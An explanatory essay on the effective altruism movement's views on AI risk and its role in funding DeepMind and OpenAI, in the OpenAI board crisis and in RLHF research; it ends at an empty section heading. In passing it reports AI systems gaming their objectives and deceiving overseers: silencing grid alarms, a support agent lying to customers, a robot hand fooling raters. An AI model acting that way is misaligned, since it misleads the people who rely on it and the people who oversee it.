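# Is the Effective Altruism Community Mistaken About AI Risk and Its Own Role in AI Research?

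## What effective altruists believe about AI, and what critics say is wrong

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out where their money and careers will do the most good. It has no membership list and no single view on AI. According to an October 2026 explainer in The Standard, its ideas go back to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference.

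The organisations came much later, starting in 2007, when Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate at least a tenth of their income. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011, when Giving What We Can and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours set up a joint parent body and voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism.

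### How AI became a leading cause

Effective altruists compare causes before they compare charities. They usually ask how much is at stake, how far extra money or work would go towards solving the problem, and how little others already spend on it. AI did well on the first and last questions. If a future system killed everyone, or permanently took control away from people, the loss would include everybody who might have lived afterwards. Longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future matter most, gives that loss enormous weight. In the movement's early years, very few people worked on AI risk, so one more researcher looked valuable even if the odds of success were poor.

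The argument holds even if the chance of catastrophe is only a few per cent, provided the stakes are large enough and someone can reduce that chance. It does not strictly depend on longtermism either, because a person who expects very powerful AI within ten years can worry about it for the sake of people alive today.

The movement's main funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Karnofsky founded it with Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Moskovitz's wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's foundation is still its most important donor. By June 2025, Coefficient Giving had directed more than $4 billion in grants to global health and farm animals as well as AI. One of its three main teams on AI risk gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 essay by a member of that team. "Capacity-building" here means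 courses, fellowships and student groups that bring people into the field.

The same team has tried to measure whether this works. In 2023 it asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Sixty per cent put something the team was funding among their top four influences. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. The team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves, and respondents may have thought of the funder because it was running the survey. The essay's author concedes both points. The 60% figure is probably too high, but it would have to be far too high for the movement's role in staffing the field to look small.

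### Rationalists, safety researchers and a disputed label

Much of effective altruists' worry about AI came from the rationalists, an online community focused on how to reason well. It formed around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for about twenty years that an AI much smarter than people might kill everyone. Effective altruists focus on how to do good. Many people belong to both groups, but a rationalist may have no interest in malaria nets, and an effective altruist may spend a career helping caged hens and think the worry about AI is overblown.

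AI safety is a separate research field, with jobs in companies, universities and government institutes. Many people in it have no tie to either movement. Before 2023, many entered the field through effective altruism, but the Coefficient Giving essay's author thinks people now more often encounter AI safety first. 80,000 Hours has made AI its focus, and some people who used to call themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. This bothers some of the old guard. One complained that the summary reading for a popular introductory course covered discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars before any risk that might kill everyone.

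Some people whom others count as effective altruists, such as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, say they are not part of the movement. Karnofsky was once Amodei's roommate and is married to his sister Daniela, who co-founded the company with him. "EA-affiliated" is a looser term for people whom the movement's organisations fund or employ, or who publicly identify with it, but people dispute that term too. A critic who includes people because of friendship or marriage will describe a much larger movement, and hold it responsible for more, than a critic who counts only people who call themselves effective altruists.

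### How members rank AI, and how worried they are

The research organisation Rethink Priorities ran the latest broad survey of the movement in 2024 and received about 1,850 responses. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (Ballan) summarises the results. Around 70% of respondents rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health and poverty, though slightly more gave AI the highest rating (35% to 30%). Biosecurity came next, with 62% rating it a top or near-top priority, compared with 19% for mental health. Global poverty was the clear leader in the first survey, in 2015, and AI has climbed steadily since.

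Effective altruists also support causes other than AI. When asked to divide up the movement's resources, respondents gave an average of 35.0% to longtermist causes (which include AI), 36.6% to people in need now and 24.3% to animals. Highly engaged respondents gave more to longtermist causes than less engaged ones did (38.9% versus 29.7%). Opinion on longtermism itself was split into two camps, for and against. Respondents who ranked AI high were more likely to reject the idea that the movement should defer to mainstream experts.

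The most recent estimates of the probability of catastrophe come from a narrower group. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment is before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

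The question was not limited to AI, and it combined two outcomes that some attendees wanted to separate. One put extinction itself below 10% and thought a permanent loss of control much more likely. The sample is also a poor guide to the wider movement. People who doubt that AI threatens humanity rarely become leaders in AI safety, and a critic on the movement's forum estimated that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking even within that field. The figures do show wide disagreement among people who attended the same event and share most of a vocabulary, with estimates that differ by a factor of nineteen.

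### Blame and credit

Critics of the movement's view of itself most often say that it exaggerates its own importance. They argue that EA-affiliated people take too much blame for speeding up AI, through early funding for DeepMind and OpenAI and the recruits they sent to the laboratories, or too much credit for making AI safer. Both claims depend on counterfactual contribution, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the person or group had not acted.

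In a hypothetical case, a donor gives a new AI laboratory the money it needs to open. Had the donor refused, there was an 80% chance that another investor would have paid six months later, and a 20% chance that nobody would have paid for three years. The expected delay is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 36 = 12 months. So the donor's counterfactual contribution is one year of the laboratory's work, rather than everything the laboratory does. The donor's replaceability is how likely someone else was to have funded the laboratory, and how soon.

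If a rival laboratory would have reached the same results nine months after the first, the field can lose no more than nine months, whatever the donor does. The acceleration then falls to 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6 months.

Of the original 12 months, 7.2 came from the unlikely case in which no one else pays. Someone who gives that case a 5% probability instead of 20% gets 7.5 months from the first calculation. Nobody can observe that case, so no archival document will show which probability is right. People who agree on every date and payment can therefore still disagree about responsibility.

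The same reasoning applies to credit. If the donor had paid for a safety technique that others would have found within six months, the donor could claim credit for only six months of safer products. Effective altruists have long asked donors and job-seekers to reason this way. The critics are asking them to apply the same reasoning evenly to themselves. Anyone who says that the laboratories would have been founded anyway also has to consider whether the safety research would have been done anyway.

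In a discussion of the post *The AI people have been right a lot* on the movement's forum, one reader thought it unclear whether the safety community had "moved the dial" on government interest or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Another answered that interpretability tools can already pick out some cases of misaligned behaviour. That is a fair reply about whether the research works, but it leaves open whether others would have done the research without the safety community.

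Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, makes the opposite charge, that the movement has done far more to speed up AI than it admits. He argues that rationalists and effective altruists spread the belief that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful, which inspired founders and investors to build it. From 2015 the movement's leaders also invited the heads of AI laboratories to speak and recruit at its conferences. He thinks they are now making the same mistake with governments, which will respond to talk of an all-powerful technology by developing it for their armies. He believes all this was foreseeable, and says that when he raised the worry with two leading rationalists in 2013, both already knew the argument and had no answer to it.

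If the memory is accurate, it is better evidence of how culpable these people were than of how much difference they made. Landau-Taylor traces many links between the movement and the laboratories, but those links alone don't establish a contribution in the sense above, and he doesn't estimate how soon others would have built the same things. He is also wrong if he means that everyone in the movement dismisses responsibility, since he notes himself that some leading figures regret their part. In a discussion of Coefficient Giving's work, one participant argued that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of the movement's recruiting, then the recruiting has probably done more harm than good so far. Another thought that "pretty plausible", but insisted that anyone who blames the movement for all three companies should also credit it with the existence of an organised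 effort to deal with the danger.

Recruitment is one area with at least some data. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, found in one analysis of its alumni that 49% were working or interning on alignment or control and 1.4% on capabilities, meaning work whose main effect is to make AI more able. A later figure from the programme put the ratio lower, at about eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. But some of the capabilities researchers would surely have gone into AI without MATS, and some of the safety researchers would have gone into safety.

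### Applied safety work

Critics say the effective altruism movement undervalues applied safety work, which means training, testing and inspecting real models rather than theorising about future ones. Some people in and around the movement do distrust this work. They argue that a method that makes a model safer often makes it more useful, and so easier to sell, and that sales pay for larger models, which arrive before anyone knows how to control them. People who think delay matters above all have judged even reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, to be harmful on balance.

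*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* applies the argument to jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that safety researchers cannot catch up with the growing complexity of the systems their colleagues build, that alignment techniques help turn models into products, and that research into dangerous capabilities can give other people ideas. A related worry is that methods for controlling today's models might fail on a system cleverer than its overseers, and that years of success with weaker models would give little warning of this.

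One reply is that if safety research at a laboratory does net harm, laboratories should spend less on it, which few people are willing to say. Researchers inside a company can also work on the strongest models and influence how their colleagues think. 80,000 Hours takes this side. It has defended listing jobs at the laboratories, and says that even a role outside safety may be the best step for some readers. The criticism therefore applies much more to some of the movement's theorists and forum regulars than to 80,000 Hours, its largest careers adviser.

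Survey responses from the 2026 summit give the critics slightly more support. When respondents were asked to pick up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options, behind advocacy and policy. But someone who thinks technical research is vital and already well funded would also have left it out, because the question was about extra resources.

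### Accident, misuse and structural risk

The remaining dispute is about what could go wrong. An accident is harm that nobody intended. For example, engineers might train a system to cut a power grid's running costs, and it might learn to silence the alarms that trigger expensive shutdowns. Misuse is using AI to cause harm, as when terrorists use a model to help make a pathogen. Structural risk arises from competition or institutions. For example, two companies might each cut their safety testing from six weeks to one because they fear the other will launch first, even though both would have preferred to keep the full six weeks.

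The scenario that made the movement famous, in which an AI with the wrong goals takes control from humanity, would be an accident on the largest scale. The Standard reports that many in the Trump administration consider such fears unfounded and exaggerated. Landau-Taylor also doubts them, which is unusual for a critic who accuses the movement of hastening the danger. He points out that the case for doom requires several things to be true together, including that superintelligence is practical to build, that it would be more or less all-powerful, that it would be hostile by default, and that present methods can produce it. He rates these premises as anything from "pretty likely but not proven" to "very unlikely but not disproven".

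Some critics suspect that the movement's money affects the evidence. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, has received funding from Effective Altruism Funds. Some researchers suggest that the movement may have influenced how the group framed its questions on existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, the lead researcher, replies that at least one survey ought to ask about existential risk. The funding is a good reason to read the questions closely, but it doesn't show that the answers are wrong.

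A middle position is that AI accidents are a serious concern, but the first bad one is unlikely to cause human extinction. One forum reader who agreed with parts of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* expected dangerous AI to do considerable damage short of extinction first, and expected slower development to leave time to learn from it.

Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but think the movement pays too much attention to AI that escapes its makers' control and too little to AI that obeys them. By 2026 many of the movement's own leaders had come to a similar view. At the summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources to go to the risk that people use AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned very slightly towards spending fewer resources on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, with an average of −0.14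 on a scale from −2 to +2. That lean came almost entirely from those who expect AI that can do most jobs to arrive after 2032.

The shift may be smaller than it looks. Several widely read memos at the event had argued for more work on human takeover, and the organisers had recommended some of them, though they doubt this changed many answers. Some respondents may also have assumed a fixed budget, so that spending more on one risk meant spending less on another. The categories also overlap. One respondent described an accident with a structural cause. They expected competition between companies and countries to lead to superintelligence, and could not see how humans would then keep control of it.

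## Early help to DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind and OpenAI both set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything a human brain can do. Both had early help from people who feared such a machine. This help is the main evidence for the charge that effective altruists and rationalists sped up the technology they warn about.

### DeepMind's first investor

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, was looking for money for DeepMind with his two co-founders. They had no product, and few investors cared about AI. One prominent researcher told Hassabis that his plan was "just nonsense", according to a newsletter from Blockworks. Hassabis decided to approach Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI organised by Yudkowsky's research institute. He spent a year trying to get an invitation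 because he wanted one minute with Thiel, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine account of the company.

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced the two men. Thiel and his firm then invested about $2.25 million in DeepMind and, according to Blockworks, got nearly half the company in return.

That price suggests Hassabis had few other offers. *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), from Tremendous, an angel investor's blog, quotes him as later saying that initial funding had been very hard to find. But Hassabis had spent a year working out how to meet Thiel, and might have managed it without Yudkowsky.

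AI researchers soon became expensive to hire. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, who had just built an unusually accurate image-recognition system, auctioned themselves to technology companies. Baidu first offered $12 million, and Google won at $44 million. Around the same time, Thiel declined to invest further in DeepMind, partly because AI had become too mainstream for him, according to *Book review*, a post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. So the introduction may have gained DeepMind about two years, or more if the founders would otherwise have given up. Even that is a guess, because DeepMind was still short of money when it sold itself to Google in 2014.

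Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who shared Yudkowsky's worries, often appears with Thiel in lists of DeepMind's funders. His fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, so it seems very unlikely that DeepMind's survival depended on his money. Elon Musk also invested, after Hassabis told him that superintelligent machines could follow people to Mars.

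Hassabis and his co-founders made Google promise not to use their technology for military purposes and to let an independent board oversee any AGI. But the sale ended Musk's stake in the company and any say he had over it.

### How OpenAI started

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, held a conference on AI. A speaker in the podcast episode *EP 7* recalled that researchers and worried outsiders hardly talked at the time and thought each other crazy or reckless. Musk attended the conference and co-founded OpenAI later that year. The forum post *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* lists this among the movement's indirect contributions, but warns that indirect support quickly gets "vague and speculative" and prefers to start with the grants.

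Musk already had other reasons to act. He had worried about AI since his talk with Hassabis some three years earlier. In July 2015 he quarrelled with Google's Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Within weeks Musk had dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers, which led to the founding of OpenAI. Musk has since said that the founders created it "to serve as a counterweight to Google" (Fortune, 2023). Altman similarly testified in 2026 that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

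Google's purchase of DeepMind therefore explains OpenAI's founding much better than the conference does. It also gives DeepMind's early helpers some indirect responsibility for OpenAI, although the founding also depended on decisions by Google, Page, Musk and Altman.

### The $30 million grant

OpenAI was over a year old when Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made its grant. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy instead proposed $30 million in general support over three years, with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

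In *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy explained that it expected most of the grant's benefit to come from the partnership with OpenAI rather than the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, and it wanted to be close enough to have some influence. It also disclosed that Karnofsky's housemates Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers. A later critic on the movement's forum was more troubled that the write-up never discusses whether the grant might speed up dangerous AI.

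How large the grant looks depends on the comparison. OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion at its launch, though the founders expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" of it in the next few years, according to the announcement in Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced* (2015). OpenAI (2024) wrote in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that announcing a billion had been Musk's idea. OpenAI received much less than $1 billion, and in a later post on its corporate structure, it put its cash donations at $137 million and its computing credits and discounts at a little over $100 million (OpenAI, 2024).

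Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $2 billion later, and its total has grown since. By 2025, SoftBank alone was putting in $30 billion, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*.

| Compared with | Amount | The $30 million grant as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Sum pledged at launch, 2015 | $1 billion | 3% |
| Cash donations received | $137 million | 22% |
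| Cash donations plus computing credits | at least $239 million | at most 13% |
| Microsoft's first investment, 2019 | $1 billion | 3% |
| Microsoft's first $3 billion | $3 billion | 1% |
| SoftBank's investment, 2025 | $30 billion | 0.1% |

The movement's largest funder supplied 22% of the cash that OpenAI raised as a charity, and that grant was 1% of what Microsoft soon put in. Both figures are accurate, though critics are more likely to cite the first and defenders the second. The 22% is the fairer figure for the years when OpenAI relied on donations. Comparisons with later funding make the grant look smaller every time OpenAI raises more money, even though its importance to OpenAI in 2017 stays the same.

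These percentages don't show what would have happened without the grant. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reviewed the funder's messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%". The commenter thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit company and gone to investors earlier. OpenAI's non-profit spent $51 million in 2018, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, $30 million would last about seven months. If the commenter is right, the grant may even have delayed the for-profit company by a few months.

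Another participant thought this overlooked the risk that OpenAI would run out of money before it had anything impressive to show. They compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. With $137 million to spend, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.99^137, or about 75%. Without the grant, OpenAI would have $107 million and the chance would be about 66%, so the grant adds about nine percentage points. But if OpenAI's backers would have paid the full $1 billion when asked, a breakthrough is almost certain with or without the grant, which then adds less than 0.002 percentage points.

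The 1% figure was only an illustration, and one participant, a former board member of the AI laboratory Vicarious, rejected the comparison. In their experience, investors paid for a good story and smaller milestones along the way. The urn comparison still shows why it matters whether the pledge was real.

The pledge was least dependable when OpenAI most needed it. Metz and colleagues describe how Musk left in February 2018 after failing to take control, and OpenAI suddenly had to find new money. That year, Altman made what Rivlin (2025) calls a "panicky" call to the investor Reid Hoffman. An instalment of $10 million a year must have been welcome then. But in 2019 OpenAI raised over $100 million from its first investors and $1 billion from Microsoft, so it would probably have survived without the $30 million.

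### What the board seat bought

Defenders of the grant mostly care about the seat. One forum participant thought it quite likely that the grant had done more counterfactual good than any other the funder had made, because the seat gave the movement influence over a very important company for a small sum. In the same discussion, someone imagined a grant that made the AI race 0.001% faster but made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, and called this an excellent trade, though nobody had measured either effect. Another participant leaned towards refusing the trade if the speed-up were 0.1%, but admitted that a decent argument could change their mind.

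Karnofsky has called OpenAI's overall effect highly debatable. According to the commenter who had talked to him, he used his board seat to encourage the company's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but it is hard to prove what any one director changes. The funder had promised to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". It had found OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" before funding them, so their later interest in alignment is weak evidence that Karnofsky's place on the board influenced them.

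In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment over four years, and one participant thought this alone made the grant worthwhile. Another replied that the promise covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If its computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, as the computing power used for training had, that fifth would be less than 0.1% of the total by 2027.

Karnofsky gave up the seat after his wife helped start Anthropic, citing a potential conflict of interest. Helen Toner, a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, joined the board, and some observers have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her. She was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

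The board said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications", as Harrison Dupré quotes it in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). More came out in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director when Altman was fired, testified that he had by then been thinking for at least a year about removing him. At the board's request, he had compiled a 52-page document with evidence of what he called "a consistent pattern of lying", according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*.

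Some of the complaints did concern safety. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the company released ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment in AI, without communicating with the board (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

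These witnesses have their own interests. Sutskever and Murati now run rival companies, and Zilis works for Musk, whose lawsuit against OpenAI a jury rejected (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But their testimony fits what the board said in 2023. It also indicates that Sutskever was central to the dismissal, and he owed his board seat to his role at OpenAI rather than to the movement.

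Altman was back within five days. Employees threatened to quit, investors pressed the directors, and Microsoft offered to hire the staff. Murati herself feared the company would collapse. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the firing, and he voted to reinstate Altman.

Before that happened, the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a proposal for the two companies to merge under Anthropic's leadership. The meeting came after the dismissal, and CNA's report gives no sign that the directors had planned it beforehand. People who suspect a takeover by effective altruists will still cite it as evidence, because Karnofsky has family ties to Anthropic.

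The claim that the grant bought oversight is only partly right. The grant gave the movement a presence on the board, and a director with ties to the funder later had one of the four votes on dismissing Altman in November 2023. The directors reversed the decision within a week because they could not make the staff stay without him. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), written by the company's chair, says the non-profit still formally controls the company, but the events of November 2023 are a good reason to doubt how much that control would matter in a crisis.

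### How much sooner AI arrived

The larger accusation is that AI would be years less advanced if the laboratories had never existed. In forum debates, estimates of this acceleration range from months to more than a decade. One participant put it at around five years on average. Another gave about a 3% chance that people close to the rationalists had sped AI up by more than ten years. A third participant was surprised by a figure as low as five years, having assumed that people meant 10 to 40.

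Another, narrower estimate is that people with effective altruist or longtermist motives working at OpenAI caused a speed-up of six months to three years. The person who gave it thought the speed-up from the $30 million grant was tiny by comparison, and said the grant was not why most of those people worked there.

None of these figures rests on a calculation that others could check, but the reasons behind them are easier to compare. DeepMind and OpenAI aimed openly at general intelligence when many researchers found the idea embarrassing. Their example made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training a single model, which drew in other investors and increased demand for better chips. The argument is that if nobody had started early, companies would have kept building narrow products for years.

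People who favour the smaller numbers reply that Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and others would have worked on neural networks anyway. Video game sales were already funding the development of the kind of chip that neural networks need. As computing got cheaper, more people could afford to try a very large model, and one of them would eventually have done so and shown investors the result.

Starting later would not necessarily delay AGI by the same amount. Even if the laboratories gave AI a ten-year head start, one participant expected a world without it to reach AGI less than four years after ours, because its researchers would start with much better chips and could quickly make the easy discoveries. This argument would fail if most progress came from ideas that build on one another and each take years to find, since better chips cannot replace a decade of research. The participant saw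 little sign that AI had developed this way. The most important disagreement in the debate is probably over whether it did.

### Manheim's quiet world

David Manheim wrote a story set in a world without the movement. In it, Yudkowsky never talks to Hassabis or Altman, Hinton never worries about AI, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories develop AI more slowly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, still comes from machine translation research, but nobody talks about general intelligence, and companies treat language models as dull office software.

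Firms patch accidents as they happen. A telephone company's AI agent, rewarded for closing complaints quickly, learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. The company apologises, and its supplier adds some monitoring. By 2027 the profits from such products fund training runs that cost billions of dollars, on chips far better than those of 2024. Models improve very fast, and by the time anyone thinks seriously about controlling them, they run much of the economy.

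Manheim argues that without the movement, AI might have started later and then moved faster, with less attention to safety. He says his story is not evidence. It also includes some convenient luck. European regulators help push ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, into licensing its technology to other firms, so chips are plentiful just before the boom. The public in his story also learns very little from several years of accidents, when it could as easily have become alarmed.

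Manheim's story weakens an assumption usually made by people who blame the movement for five years of acceleration, that those were five lost years of preparation. If nobody in the slower world was worried, few people would have used the extra years to prepare. But Manheim removes the thinkers, the companies and the safety researchers all at once, so we can't use his story to judge what any single introduction or grant was worth. If Yudkowsky had written his essays but never introduced Hassabis to Thiel, the world might have had both the warning and the extra time.

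### Presence and cause

Critics of the movement's self-image say this case shows people mistaking being present at an event for causing it. The same criticism applies to Musk. He testified that he gave OpenAI $38 million, "which they used to create an $800 billion for-profit company" (Legum, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, 2026). If early donors deserved credit for that company in proportion to what they gave, Open Philanthropy would deserve almost four-fifths as much as Musk.

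The criticism is right about the 2015 conference and largely right about the $30 million grant, since OpenAI already had rich backers and soon found richer ones. It also applies to the claim that the board seat made OpenAI care about alignment, because its leaders already cared before Karnofsky joined. It is much weaker against Yudkowsky's introduction of DeepMind to Thiel, which probably did more to speed up AI than the grant did. Few other investors were interested in DeepMind in 2010, and nobody has named another who was ready to fund it. Google's later purchase of DeepMind helped provoke Musk into starting OpenAI.

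## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and ChatGPT

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021 and was one of the two OpenAI researchers advising Open Philanthropy when it made its $30 million grant. Hoping to make AI safer, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI later used to build ChatGPT. If RLHF caused the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, safety research may have sped up AI more than the movement's money did.

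### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Someone who asks such a model how to remove a wine stain may get three more questions about stains, because web pages often contain lists of questions. RLHF then trains the model to answer the question.

In the first step, called supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a sample of prompts, and engineers train the model to imitate those answers. But good answers take a long time to write, and imitation doesn't teach the model which of two passable answers is better.

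Next, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people say which answer in each pair they prefer. Engineers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y). Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Here a is the answer the person preferred, b is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 2 and the other a score of 1, it predicts a 73% chance that the person would prefer a, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores.

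In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The danger is that the language model learns to exploit mistakes in the reward model. If raters slightly favoured long answers, for example, it might learn to ramble. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had after the first step:

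total reward = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 100 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46. The answer has to score at least that much better to be worth the change.

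### From backflips to InstructGPT

Christiano and five colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and chose the better one. With about 700 choices, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true score. Results on the Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 choices. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

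OpenAI also reported a failure in which a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the raters as if the hand was grasping the object.

Christiano had considered starting with computer-generated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use people. An early attempt with language models in 2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI that year, later started a larger language-model team, which finished its first RLHF project in 2019.

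In 2022 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers, four to nine at a time. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. The team used roughly 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

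Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

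Months before ChatGPT, the blog post *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* recommended the work even to people who cared only about capabilities, because a model trained with RLHF performed as well as one about 100 times larger. That somewhat overstated the result, since the test measured what raters liked, and RLHF made the model slightly worse on some standard benchmarks. But at least one outside reader already saw the commercial appeal.

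Post-training, which is all the training that comes after text prediction, has changed a good deal since then. Developers often replace human raters with another AI model, because good human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. They also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths questions or code that has to pass tests, where human preferences play little part. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post about OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, objects to using reinforcement learning to make models more able, but accepts RLHF as long as it doesn't dramatically improve capabilities.

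### Christiano's defence

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends RLHF research with views he had held since 2015. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI is for people to rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train it to take actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to have problems because people find consequences hard to judge and a system might behave well until it was too late to stop it.

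He had ideas for dealing with these problems, such as training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. But before 2017 most of the researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with it later. He worked on RLHF partly to overcome that objection.

He also argues that it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone has solved the basic ones. Researchers learn more about how RLHF will fail by building a system and studying it than by arguing about it. Debate and similar proposals also need many of the same components as RLHF, and researchers can't judge well whether a complicated method is practical until they have made a simple one work.

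Some safety researchers worry that RLHF hides problems by teaching a model to avoid answers that look bad but not answers that only look good, much as the robot hand only looked as if it was grasping. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes realistic examples of such deception easier to produce and study. He doubts that developers would look for a deeper solution if they didn't have RLHF, and thinks they would try many other hacks first.

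Christiano doesn't think RLHF sped up AI much by making it easier to sell. He thought RLHF mattered little to profits at the time, because training by imitation worked nearly as well, and that others would certainly have developed it by the time it mattered more. He compared avoiding RLHF for the sake of delay to opposing tax code improvements so that taxes hurt more and the public resists new ones.

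He also expected part of any delay to disappear later. If models seemed less useful than they were, companies would spend less on them at first, then increase spending very quickly once they realised their mistake. He preferred that transformative AI arrive when training runs already cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because the lower figure leaves more room for a sudden jump in spending. He expected most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones. One commenter asked why that period would be any better for safety, since reckless people would have the advanced systems too.

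In a footnote he added later, Christiano made a wild guess that his work at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who most sped up AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These two estimates are consistent, because 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

### The $10 billion reply

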